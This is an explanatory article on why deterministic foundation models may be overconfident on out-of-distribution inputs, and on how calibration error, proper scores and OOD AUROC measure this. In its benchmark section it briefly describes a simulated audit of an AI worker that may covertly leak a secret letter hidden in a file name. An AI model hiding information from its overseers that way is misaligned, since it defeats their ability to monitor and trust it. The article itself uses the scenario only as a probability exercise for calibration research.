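# Why deterministic foundation models become overconfident outside their training distribution, and how calibration error and out-of-distribution AUROC measure it

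## What does it mean for a deterministic model to be overconfident outside its training distribution?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known examples. Such a model computes probabilities along with each answer, and users want those probabilities to match how often it is right. A model is overconfident on a set of questions when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. For example, if its answers have an average probability of 0.94 and 70 out of 100 are correct, its overconfidence is 0.24. A single wrong answer at 0.94 doesn't show overconfidence, because a model whose probabilities match its accuracy would still get about 6 in 100 such answers wrong.

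Many researchers expect overconfidence to be worst on inputs unlike those in training, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A common explanation is that the model is deterministic. It runs with one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so its output doesn't reflect that other weights, which fit the training data about as well, would have led to a different answer. Judging that explanation requires defining "deterministic", "training distribution" and "confidence", because people use all of these terms in more than one sense.

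### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the calculation for a single token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Every token i in the vocabulary has its own learned vector wᵢ and a learned constant bᵢ, and its score is

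zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ.

The score is large when the two vectors line up well. Its usual name is the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a model assigns logits of 4, 1 and 0 to the three options in a multiple-choice question. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and they sum to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding, so the model's confidence in the top option is 0.94.

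Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 104, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 1 and 0. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1, so a modest difference in logits can produce near certainty. The probabilities must also sum to 100% across the available options, even when all of them are nonsense.

Dividing all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax makes the probabilities softer or sharper. In the example, the top option's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74 at T = 2 and rises to 0.997 at T = 0.5. The order of the options never changes, so confidence can change a lot while the top answer stays the same.

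### What "deterministic" covers

"Deterministic" sometimes refers to a model's weights. Training returns a point estimate, a single setting of the weights that fits the data well. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, describe this as collapsing the whole distribution over plausible weights onto a single point.

"Deterministic" sometimes refers to the computation. Once the weights and the input are fixed, a pass through the network is a series of multiplications, additions and similar steps, none of them random. Some training methods do add randomness. Dropout, for example, zeroes some of the network's internal values at random, but developers normally switch it off when the model is in use. Many recent models also contain a router, which picks a few specialised sub-networks ("experts") for each token, and the standard router simply takes the highest-scoring ones.

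In practice the "same input, same output" rule holds only approximately. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted models to this effect. The order changes with the number of requests a server handles together, which no single user controls. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B ran the same prompt alone and in several larger batches, always picking the most likely token. The output from the batch of 8 differed from the run-alone output starting at token 58, while the outputs from the batches of 32 and 128 matched it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of up to 9% in one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest, across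 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, at a common 16-bit precision. At 32-bit precision the variation almost vanished. This variation makes results harder to reproduce, but it comes from rounding and doesn't indicate what the training data left undetermined.

Sometimes "deterministic" refers to how the system picks its words. Greedy decoding always outputs the most likely token, whereas sampling outputs a token with probability 0.05 about one time in twenty. Greedy decoding prints the same token whether its probability is 0.94 or 0.40, so the reader can't tell the difference from the text. The model still computes these probabilities, but the decoder discards them after choosing the token. Most interfaces offer greedy decoding as "temperature 0", which invites confusion because the softmax formula pushes the top probability towards 1 as the temperature approaches zero. It would be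 a mistake to report that value as the model's confidence, because it results from the decoding rule.

A deterministic model has fixed weights and performs a fixed computation on each input. A chatbot that words its reply differently each time is still deterministic in this sense, because the sampling happens after the network computes its output probabilities. A deterministic model can also express uncertainty. It can assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three answers every time it gets the same question, and if its top answer is right on 40% of such questions, its confidence matches its accuracy. Determinism alone therefore does not explain why a model's confidence is too high.

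### Inside and outside the training distribution

An input is in-distribution when it is drawn from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is drawn from a different one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts these differences by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same. For example, a model trained to classify reviews of kitchen equipment as positive or negative might receive reviews of headphones, where "Broke after a week" is still a complaint. Since that rule still holds, every input has a right answer, and one can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between the two.

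Some inputs belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. If a dog-breed classifier receives a picture of a truck, no answer it can give is right, so accuracy is meaningless. The most we can ask is that the model be more uncertain about the truck than about a dog. OOD AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one.

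The correct answer for a given input can also change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model whose training ended before 2023 is later asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may well favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question looks ordinary, so a detector that checks for unusual inputs would not flag it.

Researchers also distinguish between near and far OOD inputs. For the dog classifier, an unseen breed is near and a vehicle is far. Li and Wicker fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a small, specific dataset) on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They counted other school science questions as near and questions from medicine and law as far. These are sensible judgements about subject matter, but they aren't based on an agreed measure of distance.

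Whether a question is out of distribution also depends on which stage of training is meant. Medical and legal questions are far from OpenBookQA, but not from the text used to pretrain language models, which almost certainly contains plenty of both subjects. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) accordingly distinguishes the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions. Today's assistants usually go through reinforcement learning as well, where the model generates answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so the data at that stage depend partly on the model itself. The same question can therefore be familiar from pretraining, absent from fine-tuning and unlike anything rewarded during reinforcement learning.

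*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad pretraining widens the range of inputs a model has covered, but can also make the model look robust merely because a benchmark resembles the pretraining data. The model may still fail when the task's rules, the prompt style or the available tools change.

Outsiders can rarely check what data a closed model was trained on, so a researcher who calls a test set OOD for such a model is usually making an educated guess. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also records low scores for data in the 2023 and 2024 editions.

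One way around this is to train a model on fully known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. A model that learns only from these stories, letter by letter, has seen essentially no typos. An experimenter can therefore create inputs that really are OOD, and control the degree of shift, by putting one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. However, this is a toy model, and it is unclear how far its behaviour carries over to a model with vastly broader training.

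### Three ways to read confidence

With the three-option question, confidence was the top probability. Getting a confidence value for free text is harder. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, group the available methods by where that value comes from.

A model's confidence in an answer can be calculated from its token probabilities. For a one-token answer, the confidence is the softmax probability of that token. For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, often converted to a geometric mean so that long answers are not penalised for their length. "Berlin" and "The capital is Berlin" are the same answer in different words, but each wording gets only part of the answer's total probability. Many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, so their users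 have to rely on the other methods.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This is convenient, but the percentage is itself generated text, and models produce some numbers much more often than others. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews and state its confidence each time. Across the dataset it gave eight different values, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%.

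The last method is to sample several answers and count how many agree. For a one-token answer sampled at temperature 1, this is only a slower way to estimate the token probability. An option with probability 0.94 appears in about 94 of 100 samples. Sampling can be more informative for longer answers, because it pools different wordings and chains of reasoning that reach the same answer. It also takes several times as much computation, and four samples can distinguish very few levels of confidence.

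These readings can give different results, and even a single one may change with the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured each answer's token probability after different preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured after the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt. Calling a language model overconfident therefore means very little without specifying which confidence was measured and how.

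### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the thesis

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data would not remove it. The standard example is the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it, as with uncertainty about the bias of a bent coin after only two tosses.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one bent coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads 50 times in 100. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5 for both. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives a formula for the spread of biases that remain plausible. If every bias was equally plausible at the start, the standard deviation is 0.22 after two tosses and 0.05 after a hundred. The problem is worse for a coin that has been tossed only once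 and landed heads. The estimate that best fits the data is then a 100% chance of heads, whereas averaging over all the biases gives two thirds.

Li and Wicker make the corresponding claim about foundation models, that deterministic training and inference "obscure epistemic uncertainty and yield overconfident predictions outside their training support". The support is the set of inputs that could have occurred in training, so a rare input still lies inside it. They make this claim in their introduction, citing earlier work, to motivate a method that makes the router probabilistic. It is not one of their experimental results. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, an earlier master's thesis (Li, 2025), makes the narrower claim that the deterministic router is a key contributor to overconfidence.

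The sentence contains two claims. The first, that a single probability obscures epistemic uncertainty, is nearly true by definition, as the coins show, although traces of unfamiliarity may remain elsewhere in the network. Yang and colleagues cite work in which a simple distance between a language model's internal vectors detected OOD text very well, with no randomness involved. The second claim, that determinism *yields* overconfidence, is causal and does not follow from the first, because a fixed model could in principle answer every unfamiliar question with probabilities near chance.

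Some evidence also points the other way. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial data, including ensembles of networks and a network with dropout left on, which both replace the single fixed model with many. None of the deep-learning methods gave uncertainty that rose consistently as inputs moved away from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues used only three small datasets and warn against generalising from them, but their results are enough reason to test the thesis rather than assume it. If the thesis is right, deterministic models should be more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and averaging over many models should shrink that excess more than a simple correction does, such as a better choice of temperature.

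## How does calibration error reveal overconfidence, and what can it hide?

To find out whether a model is more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, researchers need a number that they can compute on both. The usual choice is expected calibration error (ECE). It starts from a definition of calibration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state as

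P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is defined over a set of answers, so a model can be calibrated on one distribution of questions but not on another.

A test set rarely has many answers with a confidence of exactly 0.837, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far below the diagonal may represent only three answers.

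ECE reduces the diagram to one number and gives larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

### A hundred answers before and after a shift

Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65. It gets 57 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 right. That is 95% and 65%, so both gaps are zero and so is ECE. The model then answers 100 unfamiliar questions with the same confidence values, but gets only 42 of the 60 and 18 of the 40 right. Accuracy is now 0.70 and 0.45, and

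ECE = 0.60 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.45 − 0.65| = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

On average, the confidence is off by 23 percentage points, because accuracy fell and confidence did not fall with it.

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.95 in one bin, and confidence 0.45 and accuracy 0.65 in the other, would also have an ECE of 0.23, although it is badly underconfident. A high ECE is therefore evidence of overconfidence only when confidence is known to exceed accuracy.

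Average confidence minus accuracy is positive when a model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident, and calculating it requires no bins. It is 0.83 − 0.60 = +0.23 for the unfamiliar questions and −0.23 for the underconfident model. However, opposite errors cancel. Suppose the model had got 51 of its 60 most confident answers right (85%) and 32 of the other 40 (80%). Average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.83, so the difference would be zero, even though the model would be overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and underconfident by 0.15 on the second.

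*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses positive calibration error, which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the case with opposite errors, it is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, half of the ECE of 0.12. In general, ECE is the overconfident part plus the underconfident part, and average confidence minus accuracy is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of this split without bins.

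Ma and colleagues added the measure partly because rising accuracy alone can lower ECE during training. If a model's confidence is always 0.95 and its accuracy climbs from 0.60 to 0.70, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.25. Positive calibration error drops by the same amount here, since the model is overconfident throughout. Reporting average confidence and accuracy together is safer, because readers can then see which changed.

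Guo and colleagues also describe a measure for high-risk uses, maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It is 0.25 for the unfamiliar questions. But a single bin with few predictions can determine the result.

### Proper scoring rules

Another approach is to score every answer separately and average the scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

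Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to what actually happened). Lower is better for both.

Both rules are proper, which means that the true probability gets the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model's confidence is p, the expected score is

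q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. Many natural-looking rules don't have this property. With the distance |p − y| and q = 0.7, an honest confidence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a confidence of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Training on that rule would push a model towards overconfidence.

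The same equation shows why a proper score measures more than miscalibration. Berta and colleagues explain that every proper score splits into a calibration error and an uncertainty that no relabelling of the confidence values can remove. The table gives all the measures for the three cases so far.

| Case | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Positive calibration error | Maximum calibration error | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
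|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Unfamiliar questions | 0.23 | +0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Opposite errors | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The Brier score for the unfamiliar questions is 0.28, but miscalibration contributes only about 0.05 of that. The other 0.23 would remain even if someone corrected the confidence values to 0.70 and 0.45.

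The two scores also penalise extreme confidence differently. A wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 3.0 to the negative log-likelihood and one given with 0.999 adds 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, warn that negative log-likelihood can overemphasise very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to rare events.

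### How a poor model can get a good ECE

ECE is not a proper score. A model that attaches confidence 0.60 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A second model with confidence 0.90 on half of its answers and 0.30 on the other half, and matching accuracy on each half, is also right 60% of the time and also has an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is better, however, at 0.15 against 0.24 for the first model.

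Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose the top bin covers confidence from 0.90 to 1.00 and contains 50 answers at 0.92, all of them right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 45 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 shows that the model is underconfident by 0.08 in the lower half and overconfident by 0.08 in the upper half, which contains the answers users would be least likely to check.

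Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but they contain fewer answers, which makes each bin's accuracy noisier. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the measured accuracy of 10 answers at 0.80 differs from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average, by chance alone. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 0.01. ECE uses the absolute value of these differences, so chance differences in either direction count as error, and small samples push ECE up. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), one of several recent papers to deal with both problems, notes that any estimate of ECE has to account for sampling error as well as for opposite errors within bins.

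If the familiar test set has 10,000 questions and the unfamiliar one has 200, the unfamiliar set will tend to have a higher ECE even if the model is equally well calibrated on both. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers, which evens out the noise between bins but doesn't remove it.

When a test set mixes different kinds of question, ECE can hide overconfidence whatever bins are used. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.80, half to familiar questions and half to unfamiliar ones. If 45 of the familiar 50 and 35 of the unfamiliar 50 are right, then 80 of the 100 are right and ECE is zero, but the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the unfamiliar half. A model can therefore have a good ECE on a broad benchmark and still fail in the way the determinism thesis predicts, which only separate measurements on familiar and unfamiliar questions would expose.

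### Can better estimators fix ECE?

Better estimators help, but their guarantees are limited. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate an impossibility result for the squared version of ECE. If a model's confidence can take any value in some interval around c, then for every estimation method there is a distribution of data on which the average estimate misses the true value by at least c(1 − c)/2, however large the sample.

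A model whose confidence is always close to 0.5 could have very different calibration errors. In one case, every answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the squared calibration error is about zero. In another, the exact confidence value determines whether an answer is right. For example, answers at 0.50017 are always right and answers at 0.50018 are always wrong, with no visible pattern across values. The squared calibration error is then about 0.25. If no exact confidence value occurs twice in a test set, the test set can't distinguish the two cases, so any estimate of the squared error must be off by about 0.125 or more in one of them.

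Real models are unlikely to behave like the second world. Chatterjee and Barber argue that accuracy usually varies fairly smoothly with confidence, and estimation works when it does. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that outputs only a few different percentages, because we can measure the accuracy at each one. Qwen3-32B, for example, used eight values for film reviews.

Their own measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence and subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome. It then multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the differences are due to chance and their products average out to zero. If it is overconfident by 0.2 in some range, the differences there average −0.2 and the products average 0.04. In expectation, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error. It was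 closer to that error than binned estimates were across a wide range of simulated settings and in tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews.

The guarantee for rankECE is loose at ordinary sample sizes, though. With 1,000 answers, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.10 of its expected value with 95% probability, but the squared error for the unfamiliar questions above is only 0.05. The estimate's actual deviation will usually be much smaller than this bound. Like ECE, rankECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

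Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error by fitting a function that corrects each confidence value, then measuring how much it improves the score on held-out answers. If answers at 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, the function maps 0.95 to about 0.70, and the held-out score improves. An imperfect function captures only part of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate, V-ECE, cannot exceed the true error. In a benchmark of partly synthetic tasks with known calibration errors, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of 5 for problems with more classes.

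An estimate that tends to be too low is suitable here, because sampling noise won't make a calibrated model look overconfident on average. Other proposed methods smooth accuracy over nearby confidence values instead of binning, subtract an estimate of the bias, or measure the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model. Most published results for language models still use binned ECE.

### What changes for generated text

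*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that all these metrics need a confidence value for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Multiple-choice questions supply both, but they are harder to obtain for free-text answers.

If every token has probability 0.95, the product of the token probabilities, which is the probability of producing that exact text, is 0.36 for a 20-token answer and 0.006 for a 100-token one. The longer answer may be just as likely to be right, so using the product as confidence can make a model look overconfident on short answers and underconfident on long ones. The geometric mean is 0.95 for both, but it isn't the probability of any particular event, and there is no particular reason why 95% of such answers should be right.

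*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for different wordings of the same answer with a measure called Sem-ECE, which takes its confidence from repeated samples. Sem-ECE groups answers by meaning and counts each group as one answer, so the result depends on how well the grouping works.

The answers must then be graded as right or wrong. Mathematics answers can be compared with the known final answer and code can be run against tests, but open-ended answers often require a person or another language model to grade them. The grader's mistakes affect the measured calibration error. Suppose a model has 0.90 confidence in its answers and 90% of them are right, but the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of the right answers. Measured accuracy drops to 0.81, and the model appears overconfident by 0.09. Graders seem likely to make more mistakes on specialised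 subjects, and if they do, some of the apparent overconfidence on unfamiliar questions will come from the grading.

### Questions with exactly known uncertainty

With ordinary test data, nobody knows the true chance that an answer is right. Each question has one recorded outcome, so researchers can only compare averages. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by simulating three worlds that produce its questions: peer review of scientific papers, credit risk, and audits of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. In each, a model reads a short memo that omits some relevant facts, then estimates the probability of an outcome.

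The leak audit has the simplest arithmetic. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. In half of the cases, the worker writes it at a fixed position in a file name that is otherwise random. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of the eight. If the worker leaked the secret, such a match was certain. If not, it had a chance of 8 in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

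1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 = 0.765.

A model with a confidence of 0.95 here is overconfident, whatever the recorded outcome. In the other two worlds, Dai and colleagues add up the probabilities of every hidden state that fits the memo. The memos use fixed phrases for each fact, so putting the case into words neither adds nor removes information.

They score each estimate by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability p*:

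KL = p* log(p*/q) + (1 − p*) log((1 − p*)/(1 − q))

where q is the model's estimate. This is the part of the negative log-likelihood that the model could still avoid. If p* is 0.765, an estimate of 0.95 has a KL divergence of 0.20 and an equally distant estimate of 0.58 has one of 0.08, so near the extremes overconfidence costs more. But KL is never negative, and an average of it doesn't show which kind of error dominates.

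Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, each of which saw 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. In a follow-up test, they varied the number of examples for two models. In peer review, more examples made GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities worse, raising its average KL from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

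The benchmark can also test the measures themselves. Multicalibration error measures calibration gaps within many subgroups. Dai and colleagues estimated it for the true probabilities, for which the correct value is exactly zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried. They also discuss a constant predictor that gives every paper an estimate of 0.241. Because 24.1% of the simulated papers are accepted, this predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no information about any particular paper.

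ProbabilityBench tests aleatoric uncertainty more than it tests a model's reaction to unfamiliar material, so it doesn't test the determinism thesis. Its test memos come from the same simulated world as the examples, and their uncertainty comes mostly from facts left out of the memos. A version with examples from one world and test memos from a changed one would come closer to testing the thesis.

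### Temperature scaling and its limits

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that image and document classifiers typically had an ECE between 4% and 10%. They proposed temperature scaling, now the standard correction for miscalibration, which sets the softmax temperature T to the value that minimises negative log-likelihood on held-out data. This doesn't change the model's top answer, so accuracy stays the same.

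It cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. It slightly raised ECE, from 0.85% to 0.91%, for a classifier of Reuters articles that was already well calibrated. A more flexible method, which fits a whole matrix of numbers, overfitted the held-out data and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. The earlier example, with two options per question, shows what happens when this assumption fails. Confidence already matches accuracy on the familiar questions, so the best temperature is 1 and the correction changes nothing. ECE on the unfamiliar questions is still 0.23, because the held-out data contained no information about how far accuracy would fall.

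Fitting the temperature on unfamiliar questions doesn't solve the problem either. Lowering a confidence of 0.95 to 0.70 takes a temperature of about 3.5. The same temperature lowers a confidence of 0.65 to 0.54, which is still above the accuracy of 0.45. On the familiar questions, where 95% of the answers are right, it would cut confidence from 0.95 to 0.70.

Ovadia and colleagues measured this effect in 2019 by distorting test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept ECE low when the distortion was mild. As the distortion grew, ECE rose steeply but stayed clearly lower than without temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on familiar data can reduce overconfidence under shift, but how much error remains depends on the shift.

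Jin and colleagues treat poor transfer between datasets as the main drawback of temperature scaling for language models, and propose a method that changes the weights instead. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also reports that temperature can't move probability to outputs that the model ranks low. In its tests, no temperature between 0.5 and 5 combined valid outputs with well-matched probabilities as well as fine-tuning did.

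Training for calibration can partly carry over to new material. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on science and trivia questions. Calibration improved there too, but visible gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. Only about 5% of answers on one test set were right, so the estimates for that set rest on few correct answers.

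### Should model releases report calibration?

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, and that reviewers should treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. They checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The earlier GPT-4 report did include some. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

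Their case is strong for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, where developers already have graded answers and would only need to record a confidence for each. But a good ECE alone would be easy to achieve, since a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer scores close to zero. A useful report would include average confidence, accuracy, a proper score, the number of answers used and how the developers obtained the confidence. It would also list results for unfamiliar subjects separately.

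## Can a model's confidence tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones?

Calibration error isn't useful for the dog-breed classifier that receives pictures of trucks, because none of its answers can be right. OOD AUROC doesn't depend on whether answers are right, since it only compares the uncertainty score of each unfamiliar input with that of each familiar one.

### Counting pairs

The uncertainty score here is one minus the model's confidence in its top answer. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40. Pairing each unfamiliar input with each familiar one gives nine pairs, and a pair is correctly ordered if the unfamiliar input scores higher. The unfamiliar input at 0.08 scores higher than one familiar input, the one at 0.20 higher than two, and the one at 0.40 higher than all three. So 6 of the 9 pairs are correctly ordered,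 and the AUROC is 0.67. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above a threshold against the share of familiar inputs that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one unfamiliar and one familiar input, in which the unfamiliar input gets the higher score. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, the unfamiliar inputs tend to get the lower scores.

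AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten still leaves 6 of the 9 pairs in order, so the AUROC stays at 0.67, but the model's average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs rises from 0.77 to 0.98. A model can therefore become far more overconfident without any change in its OOD AUROC, and a good AUROC is no evidence that its confidence values are right.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working detector needs a single one. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar at the threshold where 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better, and an uninformative score has an FPR95 of 0.95.

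Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but in use their rarity strongly affects how often a flag is correct. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 0.30, the detector flags 70 of the unfamiliar inputs but also 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

Many papers use "AUROC" for a different quantity, error AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose the model is wrong on the familiar input scored 0.30 and the unfamiliar input scored 0.40, and right on the other four. Both wrong answers have higher scores than all four right ones, so the error AUROC is 1, although the OOD AUROC of the same scores is 0.67. This model's confidence is therefore much better at showing which answers to check than which inputs are unfamiliar.

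### What the detectors rank

Maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in its top option, is the simplest basis for a score. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the options:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all the options are equally likely. For the earlier three-option question, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.27 out of a maximum of 1.10.

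Other scores use the logits directly. Adding 100 to every logit in that example leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the largest logit by 100 and lowers the energy score, −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), from −4.07 to −104.07. If unfamiliar inputs make all the logits smaller, these scores can detect the shift that the softmax discards.

For longer texts, a common score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ)

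where pₜ is the probability of token t and n is the number of tokens. This is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.95, perplexity is 1.05, and if every token has probability 0.25, it is 4. Researchers calculate it either for text that the model has generated or for the text it receives, and these can behave very differently.

Distance-based detectors ignore the output probabilities and look at the vectors inside the network. A typical one averages the hidden vectors of a text's tokens into one vector z. It does the same for many training texts, and finds the mean μ of the results and their covariance matrix C, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then

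MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

The squared distance is large only if a text deviates from the mean by more than the training texts usually do in that direction. Suppose the training vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A text 10 units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 1, while a text 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of 100.

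The relative Mahalanobis distance takes an input's distance to the familiar data and subtracts its distance to a broad background collection, such as ordinary web pages. Odd formatting may put a text far from both, and the subtraction keeps that shared distance from making the text seem unfamiliar. In models with a router, the router's choice of experts can also be used to score how unfamiliar an input is.

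### Why perplexity sometimes wins

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared these scores on a news summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. They counted articles from other publishers as near OOD, and forum posts and chats as far OOD. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the perplexity of the generated summaries had an OOD AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance, because the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of these articles than of BBC articles. The relative distance, computed from the same summaries, had an AUROC of 0.958.

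Part of the explanation may be that the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Each token in a stock phrase like this is easy to predict, so the phrase is likely to have low perplexity even if it is useless as a summary.

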